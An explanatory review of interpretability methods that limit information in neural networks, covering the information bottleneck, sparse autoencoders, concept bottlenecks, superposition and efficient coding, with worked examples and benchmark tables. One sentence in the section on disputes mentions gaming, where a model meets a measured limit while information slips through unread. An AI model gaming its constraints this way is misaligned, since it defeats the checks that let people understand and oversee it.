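# Can information constraints make models interpretable without a capability penalty?

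## What is being limited, and what counts as interpretable

A neural network turns an input into a prediction through layers of arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, are set by training rather than by hand, so the resulting procedure is hard to read. Interpretability research tries to understand it. Most methods search for structure in a finished model, but a smaller family builds structure in beforehand by limiting the information that the model's internal states can carry. Researchers hope that a model limited in this way will keep only the information that matters, in a form that a person can follow. But the model may predict less well, or it may stay within the limit and still be as hard to read as before.

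Suppose a bike-share operator wants to forecast rentals from the hour, the weather and the day of the week. An ordinary network receives all three at full precision and mixes them freely. A constrained network instead passes each input through a narrow channel, so that only a few bits about it reach the rest of the network. In training, the channels learn to keep the distinctions most useful for the forecast, which probably include 8 a.m. versus 11 a.m. but not 3 a.m. versus 4 a.m. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, ran a version of this and found that a few bits, mostly about the hour, gave most of the full model's performance. This shows the operator which information matters for the forecast, but the part of the network that turns those bits into a forecast is as hard to understand as before. Whether the model counts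 as interpretable therefore depends on what one wanted to know, and whether the constraint reduced performance depends on what the model is compared with.

### Counting bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If a variable is equally likely to be any of four periods of the day (night, morning rush, midday or evening rush), its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as much information as the answers to two fair yes-or-no questions.

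Mutual information, I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by knowing another. If X is one of four equally likely periods of the day, its entropy is 2 bits. A message Z that reports only whether it is rush hour leaves two periods possible, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the period. If noise flips the message one time in ten, it carries only 0.53 bits.

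A message that separates night and morning from midday and evening also carries 1 bit about the period, but it carries no information about rentals if they depend only on rush hour. The information bottleneck, the standard training objective in this area, therefore both penalises information about the input and rewards information about the target.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), measures how far a distribution P departs from a reference Q, and is zero only when the two agree. Mutual information is an average of such divergences, here between each period's distribution of messages (P) and the whole day's (Q). Without noise, each period always produces the same message, and each message makes up half of the day's total, so every divergence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit and the average is again 1 bit.

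In a real network the overall distribution of messages is hard to compute, so researchers substitute a guess, called the reference distribution. Suppose the guess gives "rush hour" a probability of only a quarter. The two rush periods now score log₂ 4 = 2 bits each and the other two 0.42, for an average of 1.21. A wrong guess can only overstate the true average. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) uses this fact in a trainable method. It fixes the reference distribution in advance and penalises the divergence from it, which is an upper bound on the bits that a noisy layer passes. Telling ten handwritten digits apart takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and as theory predicts, the paper's digit classifier made far more errors once the penalty pushed the layer below that.

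### Representations, features and superposition

The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is its representation of that input, with one number per unit, or neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". (An input feature is something plainer, a column in the data such as the hour.)

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, which they admit is slightly circular. They objected to the second because a protein-folding model might discover a chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*,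 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that a feature's activation has to predict the concept and also affect how the model behaves with respect to it.

The easiest model to read would give every feature its own neuron. Trained networks often don't, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Elhage's group trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

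An idealised version, with arrows of length one and features either fully on or off, shows how this can work. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature also produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. This can fail when two features are active. If they are not neighbours, both of their readings fall below zero, and the absent feature between them gets a positive one. But when each feature is absent 90% of the time, only about one input in twelve has two or more active features, and the occasional error does less harm than permanently dropping three features.

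The general condition is simple. In the same kind of toy model, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) sets out, the directions can all stand at right angles as long as the represented features do not outnumber the layer's width. Beyond that they have to overlap. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn the overlap into a number. They take each feature's share of total activation, compute the entropy of those shares, convert it into an effective number of features, and divide by the number of neurons. Five equally used features in two neurons give 2.5. (This entropy describes how activity spreads across features. It does not count bits about the input.)

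This complicates the hope that tight limits bring clarity. A narrow layer is itself a limit, and here it produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. However, Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

### Kinds of limit

People use "information limit" loosely for at least five different restrictions.

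| Limit | What it bounds | Does it cap bits about the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Bits through a noisy channel | The average information that a layer's message carries about the input | Yes |
| Active units | How many entries of a representation may be nonzero for one input | Only loosely |
| Energy | The summed squares of the activations, and usually of the weights | Only in the presence of noise |
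| Nonzero weights | How many connections the network has | Only loosely |
| Labelled concepts | Which subjects the units may report on | Only if the units pass on bare labels |

Only the noisy channel is an information constraint in the strict sense. The noise is essential because a single noise-free real number, written to enough decimal places, could encode a whole photograph.

Limits on active units show most clearly that a sparse code can still carry a lot of information. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. With 32 active entries out of 32,768, the choice of which entries fire can convey about 360 bits, not counting how strongly each fires. Doubling the dictionary lets that choice convey another 32 bits at the same sparsity. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour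 and colleagues (2024) likewise warn that larger dictionaries have a looser information bottleneck. They add that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active entry per input could rebuild everything perfectly and be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

Without noise, a network can meet an energy limit by shrinking its activations, which loses no information. Halving every activation, for example, cuts the energy to a quarter. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) therefore penalises squared weights as well as squared activity, since large weights could otherwise make up for tiny activations. The added penalty prevents this workaround but still doesn't limit the number of bits.

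In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limit the number of nonzero weights and estimate how many bits are needed to specify which weights those are. These bits describe the model rather than the information it holds about a particular input.

Labelled concepts are the only one of these constraints that restricts what the information is about. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resize one layer so that it has a unit per concept, and train each unit to match human labels. They use 10 clinical signs for knee x-rays and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, for birds. Barez and colleagues call this a semantic constraint, as opposed to structural ones such as sparsity. In principle, 112 yes-or-no answers carry at most 112 bits, but in two of the three ways of training the bird model the units pass on real-valued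 scores, so this limit does not apply.

### Meanings of "interpretable"

The evidence for these methods uses the word in four ways, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The most modest kind of interpretability is knowing which inputs matter. In the bike-rental model, one can see that the hour gets most of the bits, and which hours the model does not distinguish. Murphy and Bassett say they cannot tell how the model uses the information, and describe this as the trade-off for allowing it to be complex.

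A more ambitious definition of interpretable is that each unit has a single meaning. Whittington's group apply this standard by asking whether every neuron responds to at most one underlying factor of the task. The standard is modeled on cell types known from neuroscience, such as the grid cells that track an animal's location. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) connects such cell types to the same two constraints, nonnegative firing and low energy use. A unit can meet this standard and still represent something people have no word for.

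Others look for small traceable circuits. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that produces a given behaviour, drawn as nodes and the connections between them. In the weight-sparse work, researchers count connections because a person can follow a dozen but not a million. They concede that size is only a proxy for interpretability, and they spent about a researcher-day on each circuit they read by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights, rather than whole circuits, have explanations.

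Finally, some models use concepts that a person can name and edit. A radiologist using a concept bottleneck model can override its prediction of "bone spur present" and see whether the predicted arthritis severity changes. The network that predicts bone spurs from pixels is still a black box.

"Legible" is a stricter term than any of these. A model is legible when a person can predict its behaviour from the meanings of its units or messages. Knowing which inputs matter falls well short of this standard. The other three could meet it, but only if somebody checks the predictions.

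### Measures of what a limit costs

A capability penalty is performance lost, or extra compute needed, compared with an unconstrained model. The most familiar measure is accuracy on the same task. Koh and colleagues found no accuracy penalty for the concept bottleneck on x-rays, where they report a typical error of 0.418 on the severity scale, compared with 0.441 for a standard model. But on bird photographs, their best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the standard model.

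Language model performance is usually measured by loss, roughly how poorly the model predicts the next word of a text. One can measure how much higher a constrained model's loss is at equal training compute, or how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss as an unconstrained model. Both describe the same gap, but it can look much smaller when stated as loss. If ten times the compute cuts loss by a tenth, a constrained model with 11% higher loss is only as good as an unconstrained model trained with a tenth of the compute.

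The largest autoencoder in the 2024 study by Gao and colleagues had 16 million dictionary entries. They substituted its reconstruction for the real activations inside GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A common score measures how much of the increase in loss from setting the activations to zero is avoided by using the reconstruction instead, and this autoencoder scored 98.2%. But zeroing that layer raises the loss so much that even poor reconstructions score well. If the intact model had a loss of 2 and the zeroed one a loss of 12 (invented figures), a score of 98.2% would still leave the loss at 2.18. With the reconstruction substituted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of its pretraining compute. Since OpenAI fitted this autoencoder to a finished model, that figure measures what the sparse code misses, not how much worse GPT-4 would have been if it had been trained under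 the limit from the start.

Weight-sparse transformers have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with equal loss, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to reach that loss.

### Where the views part

In Murphy and Bassett's view, limiting the bits at each input reveals where a prediction comes from without restricting what the model can compute. The efficient-coding view, which Whittington and colleagues put into mathematics, is that scarce resources alone can push neurons towards single meanings. Researchers who build sparse dictionaries leave the original model unchanged and look for readable units in a sparse code of its activations. One objection to using bits in particular is that any reversible recoding leaves mutual information unchanged, so a short message can still be unreadable. The dispute is partly about whether legibility comes from the limit itself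 or from something that accompanies it, such as nonnegative activity or human labels. It is also about how much capability is lost, which can depend on the measure chosen, and about gaming, in which a model meets the measured limit while information that the limit should exclude or make readable still passes through unread.

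## Limiting the bits a model receives about each input feature

People who want a readable model usually restrict how its inputs combine. An additive model, for instance, learns one curve for the hour and another for the temperature, then adds the values from each. Anyone can inspect the curves, but the model can't represent that 8 a.m. is busy on a Tuesday and quiet on a Sunday. Murphy and Bassett think this restricts the wrong thing. They let the network combine its inputs in any way, but limit how much information it receives about each one. *Where is the information in data?*, their plain-language overview, describes this as making the model "pay for every bit". A person can then see which distinctions within each input the model kept.

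If limiting the bits a model receives about each input feature works, the model becomes easier to understand with no limit on what it can compute. The argument for this relies on the mathematics of compression and on a choice about where in the network to compress.

### The objective

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck (IB) in 1999. Call the input X, the target Y, and the model's internal message about the input Z. Training should then minimise

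β I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y)

The first term charges for bits about the input, the second gives credit for bits about the target, and β is the price. At β = 0.1, a bit about the input is worth passing on if it adds more than a tenth of a bit about the target. (Some papers attach β to the other term, so that a large β means weak compression.)

Suppose that, in the earlier example of four equally likely periods of the day, demand is high during the morning and evening rush and low otherwise. A message that gives the exact period carries 2 bits about the period and 1 bit about demand, so it scores 2β − 1. A message that gives only whether it is rush hour carries 1 bit about each, so it scores β − 1. An empty message scores 0. Lower is better, so the rush-hour message is best when β is between 0 and 1, and the empty message is best when β is above 1. Minimizing the score therefore removes the difference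 between the morning and evening rush without anyone having to label it irrelevant.

Nobody can compute these two quantities directly for data like photographs or hospital records, so the variational information bottleneck (VIB) of Alemi and colleagues replaces each with a bound that a neural network can compute.

The encoder is a noisy network. It takes an input x, produces a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and outputs the message z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε is fresh noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Since ε doesn't depend on the network's weights, training can adjust μ and σ by the usual gradient methods.

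The charge for bits comes next. I(X;Z) is the average of log p(z|x)/p(z), where p(z) is the distribution of messages over all inputs. A fixed reference r(z), normally the standard bell curve, takes the place of p(z). The substitution has an exact cost:

average of D(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖r(z))

The last term, the mismatch between the actual messages and the reference, is the amount by which the penalty overstates the bits, as *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) also notes. With bell curves on both sides the penalty also has a simple formula, which for each dimension of the message is

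½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This comes out in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts it to bits.

For the credit term, write I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). A second network, the decoder, takes the message and outputs probabilities q(y|z) for the target. The average of −log q(y|z) is the ordinary training loss of a classifier. It can't fall below H(Y|Z), because no set of predicted probabilities does better on average than the true ones. So H(Y) plus the average of log q(y|z) is a lower bound on the information about the target. H(Y) belongs to the data and training can't change it, so it drops out. What is left is the VIB loss:

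β × average of D(p(z|x)‖r(z)) − average of log q(y|z)

Apart from the constant H(Y), this is an upper bound on the information bottleneck (IB) objective. Reducing it lowers that bound but doesn't guarantee the best possible code.

The ceiling can be loose even in a simple case. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is equally likely to take either value, and the encoder puts "no" at −0.9 and "yes" at +0.9, with a variance of 0.19 around each. The formula gives ½(0.81 + 0.19 − 1 − ln 0.19) = 0.83 in natural units, or about 1.2 bits, but the feature can carry at most 1 bit. The true figure, computed by numerical integration, is about 0.92 bits, and the remaining 0.27 or so is the mismatch term. The mismatch arises because the distribution of messages has two peaks and the reference has one, even though both have the same mean and variance.

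So the bits in the training loss are upper limits, as are the bit counts in the tabular experiments below. Murphy and Bassett (2023), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, call the divergence "a rather poor estimate" of mutual information and use a better one for measurement. They draw a batch of inputs with their messages and compare each message's probability given its own input with its average probability across the inputs in the batch. The result is a lower bound if that average includes the message's own input and an upper bound if it leaves that input out. With batches of 1,024, the two bounds were about 0.01 bits apart.

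This precision depends on each channel carrying very little information. The lower bound cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024, so it would underestimate the information in a channel carrying dozens of bits.

### Why the limit has to come before the features meet

In the original version, the encoder receives the whole input at once, so it can compute the answer before compressing, and the message can be any function of the input, however complicated. Murphy and Bassett think this rules out interpretability. Their smallest example is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two binary inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. An optimal one-bit message groups 01 with 10, and 00 with 11. This message is the answer itself, so a person who looks at it learns nothing about what either input contributed.

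Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, show the same failure with pictures. They made seven two-tone images, each with one bit of entropy in its colour, and trained networks to predict the colour at a point from its position. With one bottleneck on the full position, the results were nearly identical for a checkerboard, a circle and a much more intricate pattern. The information in the message stayed high until β reached 1, then dropped to zero. The rush-hour arithmetic explains why. When the input fully determines the target, the best message is the target itself, which scores β − 1 for every picture.

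Using separate bottlenecks for the horizontal and vertical coordinates revealed differences between the images. The checkerboard required one bit about each coordinate, so 2 bits of input information provided 1 bit about the output, and the information disappeared at β = 0.5 instead. Patterns that varied only from left to right used no vertical information. However, the method couldn't distinguish two such patterns that differed only in frequency, because it measures how much information each coordinate supplies, not what the network does with it.

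This is the distributed information bottleneck. Each feature xᵢ gets its own encoder, message zᵢ and penalty, and the decoder receives all the messages together. The loss, averaged over the data, is

β Σᵢ D(p(zᵢ|xᵢ)‖r(zᵢ)) − log q(y|z₁, …, z_N)

The encoders and decoder can be arbitrarily complex. The only structural rule is that the hour and the weather must pass through separate channels before the model combines them, so any information that comes through the hour's channel must have come from the hour.

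A feature that receives few bits may still be related to the outcome. If two features overlap, as season and temperature do, one of them may receive almost no bits because the other supplies the same information with fewer bits. A low allocation shows only that the model can do without the feature when it has the others.

Information theorists developed the distributed bottleneck for communication, such as when several cameras have to compress their pictures separately before a central station combines them. A 2020 survey by Zaidi, Estella-Aguerri and Shamai, *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, sets out the theory for observations that are independent of one another once the target is known. Input features such as season and temperature generally don't meet this condition, so the theorems about how close one can get to the optimum don't apply to Murphy and Bassett's method, although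 its objective is still sensible.

Noisy messages also let the method find information about the output that an all-or-nothing choice of features would miss. With XOR, knowing one input completely and the other not at all gives no information about the output. But if each input goes through a channel that carries half a bit, which means flipping it 11% of the time, the two messages together carry about 0.29 bits about the output. In both cases, the total information received about the inputs is one bit. Murphy and Bassett found the same kind of gradual increase in a three-input circuit built only from XOR gates, where the best choice of whole inputs jumps from giving no information about the output to giving all of it.

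### Reading what a channel keeps

Choosing β in advance is hard because nobody knows how many bits a problem needs. Murphy and Bassett avoid the choice by raising β during a single training run. In the tabular experiments, they raise it from 0.00002 to 2 in equal logarithmic steps. The network starts out close to an ordinary unconstrained one, and by the end its output no longer depends on its input. For the bike data, the run takes a couple of minutes on one graphics card. Each point in the run gives a different approximation, with its own division of bits among the features, and they interpret the whole series rather than any one model. They reason that people can't take in a complicated relationship all at once, but may be able to follow it if the detail arrives gradually.

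The division of bits shows how much the model receives about a feature. To see which distinctions those bits preserve, one compares the codes for different values. Each value, such as 8 a.m., has its own bell curve in the space of messages, and the Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two such curves overlap:

BC(p, q) = ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) dz

The coefficient is 0 when the curves never overlap and 1 when they coincide, so that the decoder can't distinguish the two values. For the yes-or-no feature encoded at ±0.9, it is about 0.12, so the decoder can nearly always distinguish them. Computing the coefficient for every pair of values gives a matrix (24 by 24 for the hour) that a person can view as an image.

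The picture is necessary because the same number of bits can preserve quite different distinctions. The two codes below each carry exactly one bit about the four periods of the day.

| Pair of periods | Overlap in a hard grouping | Overlap in a soft grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Morning rush, evening rush | 1 | 0 |
| Night, midday | 1 | 0 |
| Night, morning rush | 0 | 0.5 |
| Morning rush, midday | 0 | 0.5 |
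| Midday, evening rush | 0 | 0.5 |
| Evening rush, night | 0 | 0.5 |

The hard code is the yes-or-no message about rush hour. The soft code uses four signals arranged in a circle. For each period, a coin toss selects one of two adjacent signals. The period shares one of these signals with the period before it and the other with the period after it. The signal has 2 bits of entropy, 1 of which comes from the coin toss, so it carries 1 bit about the period. No decision tree could reproduce this code, because the periods don't divide into separate groups.

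Murphy and Bassett found a soft code for the day of the week in the bike data. It mainly separated weekends from working days, with intermediate degrees of overlap elsewhere. They warn that readers tend to picture "one bit" as a single yes-or-no question and so over-interpret what they see.

### What the bits bought on tables of data

The bike-share dataset has 12 columns describing the date, time and weather. With about two bits in total, the model separated the commuting periods, the middle of the night and all other times. It also roughly distinguished hot from cold, but had no information about the season or whether it was a working day.

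At four bits, the model added the working-day column and began to distinguish the evening commute from the morning one. At eight and sixteen bits, it used nearly all the information in the hour (at most log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits), resolved temperature more finely and separated winter from the warmer seasons. This order is sensible enough to explain to the bike-share operator, which counts in the method's favour.

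The four-bit model also performed about as well as an additive model that received all 12 columns at full precision. This is the best evidence for Murphy and Bassett's position, because it suggests that an additive model loses more by forbidding interactions than their model does by discarding nearly all the detail. But both models had errors of about 100 rentals per hour, more than twice the 38 that the best version of Murphy and Bassett's model reached.

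Murphy and Bassett compared their method with five others. The neural additive model (NAM) and NODE-GAM learn a separate effect for each feature and add the effects together. NODE-GA²M also allows effects for pairs of features. LassoNet is a neural network that gradually drops whole features, and NODE is an unrestricted model built from many small decision trees. The tasks were to predict bike rentals, wine quality, deaths in intensive care (the two MIMIC datasets) and the relevance of search results (Microsoft).

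| Method | Bikeshare (error) | Wine (error) | MIMIC-II (AUC, %) | MIMIC-III (AUC, %) | Microsoft (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | 99.9 | 0.71 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 0.5908 |
| NODE-GAM | 100.7 | 0.71 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.5821 |
| NODE-GA²M | 49.8 | 0.67 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 0.5618 |
| LassoNet | 46.0 | 0.68 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 0.5667 |
| NODE | 36.2 | 0.64 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 0.5570 |
| Distributed IB | 38.0 | 0.62 | 84.9 | 80.2 | 0.5790 |

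Lower errors and higher AUCs are better. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

The distributed bottleneck has the best score on wine and on MIMIC-II, although its lead on MIMIC-II is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about one point. On bike rentals it scores close to NODE. On MIMIC-III it scores worse than even the plain additive models, and on the Microsoft data those are the only models it beats. Murphy and Bassett describe the performance on several of the datasets as "only middling".

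I would not read either the wins or the losses as a measurement of what the information limit costs.

None of the baselines is the same network with its channels removed, so the gap on MIMIC-III could come from the type of network rather than from the bottleneck. Because β starts near zero, the sweep also includes models whose channels barely limit information, which makes them close to ordinary machine learning models. The table therefore mostly shows that a model can encode each feature separately and still be reasonably accurate. Evidence about tight limits has to come from the curve of error against bits, which varies widely between datasets. In MIMIC-II and in a dataset that relates the levels of 77 proteins to groups of mice, the model needed information from many features at once.

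### What the method leaves unread

Murphy and Bassett acknowledge that their method doesn't show how a model uses its bits. The matrices for the two-bit bike model, for example, don't show whether commuting hours raise or lower the forecast, or whether the effect reverses at weekends. An additive model's curves show the direction of each effect.

Those curves have problems too. On the bike data, the additive model gave temperature and apparent temperature contradictory effects, presumably because it couldn't represent how features interact. A partial account of a model that fits well may be more useful than a readable account of one that fits badly. Murphy and Bassett suggest using their method to choose a smaller set of features for a model whose effects people can follow, and don't claim that it replaces other methods.

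At very low bit counts, a person might be able to describe the decoder fully with a short lookup table, however complicated its internal arithmetic. If the codes were hard, four bits would allow only about sixteen typical combinations of messages, and a person could list the forecast for each. At sixteen bits the table would need about 65,000 rows, and soft codes don't reduce to a table so neatly. So this would work mainly at the bit counts where the model is least accurate.

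### Circuits and glass

Much of the later work is in physics, where knowing which measurements matter is often valuable in itself. Murphy and Bassett first tested the method on a circuit of logic gates with ten binary inputs and one output. They knew the wiring, so they could check the answer. They computed how much each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the inputs reveals about the output. In the 2023 study, one sweep of β found most of the most informative subsets without searching all of them. The first input it picked out was the third, which passes through the fewest gates on its way to the output.

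On smaller circuits, the order in which inputs appeared in the sweep matched their ranking by Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among inputs. In the circuit made of three XOR inputs, Shapley values show only that the inputs matter equally, but the sweep also shows that they work together. Predictive information grows very slowly at first, a sign that each input is of little use without the others.

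The more ambitious test used simulated glass. When glass deforms under stress, small groups of particles suddenly rearrange, and physicists want to know which structural features predict this. Murphy and Bassett described each neighbourhood by 100 numbers, the densities of small and large particles at various distances from the centre. Half the neighbourhoods were about to rearrange, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For gradually cooled glass, one bit from the 100 measurements gave 71.8% accuracy and twenty bits gave 91.3%. For rapidly cooled glass, the figures were 69.5% and 85.4%.

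That first bit combined partial bits, mostly from two densities near the centre, each encoded as a simple threshold. In the twenty-bit model of the rapidly cooled glass, one channel in effect counted the particles in a nearby shell. A physicist can use both descriptions. With the bottleneck, the most informative distances were at the troughs of the average density, whereas an earlier analysis had found them at the peaks.

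Still, a linear classifier with access to all 100 densities was about as accurate as the twenty-bit model. Murphy and Bassett acknowledge that the relationship between these measurements and rearrangement is essentially linear. So combining inputs in complicated ways did little to improve accuracy here, and the twenty-bit model's benefit was showing which parts of each measurement mattered.

In later related work, *Machine-learning optimized measurements of chaotic dynamical systems via the information bottleneck* (2023) uses a bottleneck to design measurements of chaotic systems. *Which bits went where?* (2024) uses one to break down the flow of information between processes over time, and its examples include data from mice. *Comparing the Information Content of Probabilistic Representation Spaces* (Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett, 2025) compares the information that different representations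 contain.

Other researchers have mostly had different aims. *Distributed Information Bottleneck Theory for Multi-Modal Task-Aware Semantic Communication* (2025) returns to the original problem of sending data efficiently from several sources. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) compresses a system's past and future each as a whole, so it doesn't attribute information to separate input features. Neither study puts a separate channel on each word that a language model receives.

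### Pixels and tokens

The bike-share columns already have meanings before training. The method relies on this because it describes a model in terms of the pieces a person has divided the input into. Murphy and Bassett's 2022 paper shows how much the division matters. They trained a network to predict the colour at each position in the *Mona Lisa*. When they split position into horizontal and vertical coordinates, the compressed versions of the painting broke up into rectangular blocks, and when they split it along six axes, the shapes were diamond-like. In one of the two-tone images, even a single slanted boundary had no compact description in horizontal and vertical terms.

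The inputs in those experiments were coordinates. An image classifier receives the brightness of each pixel, and the same pixel may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next. A channel on that pixel could show how precisely the model distinguishes brightness levels there, averaged over all photographs, but it would be hard to learn from this what makes something a cat. Dividing the image into objects first would require another model to find them, and that model would be unconstrained.

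In a second version of the glass experiment, which is closer to text, Murphy and Bassett gave the network the positions of individual particles rather than densities. Particles have no natural order, so they used a shared encoder for all particles of a type and passed the encoded messages to a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. In the rapidly cooled glass, a model using 66 bits per neighbourhood received most of its information from particles in low-density bands near the centre, and almost no information about the particles' direction. Murphy and Bassett had not specified in advance that distance was the useful quantity. This result is encouraging for text because a language model also applies the same encoding to every token (a word or piece of a word) before a transformer combines them.

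But a shared channel on each token would have to select what information to keep before the model had any context. It could merge "Tuesday" with "Thursday" everywhere, but it couldn't merge them only in sentences where the day makes no difference. The quantities are also much larger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 15.6 bits per token, so a passage of 1,000 tokens could contain more than 15,000 bits. The matrix of overlaps between tokens in the vocabulary would have over a billion distinct pairs. Murphy and Bassett replaced their usual curves with heatmaps for only 100 density measurements, because the curves would have been unintelligible.

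Murphy and colleagues have come closest to text in *Surveying the space of descriptions of a composite system with machine learning* (Murphy, Zhang and Bassett, 2024; published in *Physical Review Letters*, June 2025), which studies sequences of letters. It gives each letter its own channel and looks for codes whose messages share as much information as possible, rather than codes that predict a separate target. After the researchers converted the soft codes into hard groups, the results showed familiar patterns, such as "th" at the start of four-letter words and "ing" at the end of eight-letter ones.

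The same study's results on 4×4 sudoku boards were less encouraging. Codes that repeated similar information across squares were intuitive. For example, each square might reveal only whether it held one particular digit. The researchers called codes "less comprehensible" when their information emerged only from combinations of squares, and the most extreme of these was an intricate pattern spread across the board. Language depends heavily on combinations, so this is worrying for anyone hoping to understand a text model by reading its channels separately.

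Moving the channels deeper into a language model, where context is available, would not solve the problem. Each position's internal state there can depend on all the words before it, so a message from that position could be any function of those words. A single bottleneck on the whole input has the same difficulty, which the distributed version avoids only by compressing the features before they mix.

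## Efficient coding: whether scarce resources produce single-purpose units

With a distributed bottleneck, a person can see what enters a network but not what the units inside it represent. Neuroscientists face the same problem whenever they record from a brain, but some cells have simple roles, such as tracking the animal's location or the angle of an edge. Efficient coding is the theory that sensory systems represent natural stimuli using as few resources as they can, and some of its supporters think such cells exist because of this economy. If they are right, designers of artificial networks might get interpretable units just by making the right resource scarce.

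### Saving impulses

The psychologist Fred Attneave argued in 1954 that a brain could not use everything its senses sent it unless much of that input was repetition. Horace Barlow, a Cambridge physiologist, recalls in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) that he arrived at the same idea soon afterwards. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he hypothesized that neurons at each relay between the senses and the brain recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here means the unused share of a channel's capacity, 1 − H/C, where H is the information the channel carries and C is the most it could carry.

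Barlow's relays reduce the number of impulses, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send along their fibres, and not the number of bits about the input, so their constraint is not strictly an information constraint.

His smallest example has two incoming fibres, A and B, and two outgoing ones, X and Y. Both inputs fire rarely, and B hardly ever fires without A. The relay saves impulses by giving the commonest input the cheapest output and the rarest input the most expensive one. With invented frequencies, his code looks like this:

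| Input | Frequency | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| A and B | 12% | 2 | Y | 1 |
| A alone | 7% | 1 | X | 1 |
| B alone | 1% | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

The average number of impulses falls from 0.32 to 0.21, and the code loses no information. Y fires exactly when B does, so it is as readable as B. X fires when A and B differ, and Barlow points out that nobody could understand such a unit from its response to either input alone. But if A and B are light detectors at neighbouring points, X marks a boundary between light and dark, which is easy to understand. Recoding to use fewer impulses gave X a new meaning, but whether a person can understand it depends on what A and B represent.

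Each impulse can also carry more information when impulses are rare. By Barlow's formula for capacity, a fibre that fires in half of its time slots carries at most 2 bits per impulse (1 bit per slot), while one that fires in 1% of its slots carries at most 8 bits per impulse (0.08 bits per slot). Spreading a message over many fibres that seldom fire therefore reduces the number of impulses needed. Barlow speculated that at the highest level only a few cells, perhaps just one, might be active at any moment.

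*Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) separates two sources of redundancy: unequal use of the available symbols and dependence between symbols. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry 4.76 bits per character. English uses some letters much more than others, which lowers the figure to 4.03, and dependence between neighbouring letters lowers it to about 1.4. Unequal use wastes 15% of the capacity and dependence another 55%. Researchers have found neurons that seem to correct for each kind of redundancy.

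### A fly's neuron and the retina's filters

Laughlin (1981), in *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity*, measured how often different contrasts occur in a fly's natural surroundings, such as lakeside vegetation. He then recorded how strongly the fly's large monopolar cell, which receives signals from the eye's light detectors, responds to sudden changes in contrast.

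A neuron with a limited range of responses carries the most information when it uses every level equally often, provided that noise is the same at each level. This fixes the whole response curve:

f(s) = ∫ p(s′) ds′, taken over all contrasts s′ up to s

So the response to a contrast should equal the share of contrasts that fall below that contrast. With ten response levels, each would cover a tenth of the contrasts the fly meets, and the curve would be steepest where contrasts are most common. The measured curve closely matched this prediction, which Laughlin had derived from the scenery alone.

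It is strong evidence that economy shapes a neuron, but it concerns one neuron and one quantity, so it can't tell us whether two quantities should get separate neurons. Adaptation also complicates readability. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) stresses that efficient coding requires sensory systems to respond to their context. If a cell rescales itself to each new scene, the same response will stand for different contrasts in different scenes, and a person reading the cell will also need to know the surroundings.

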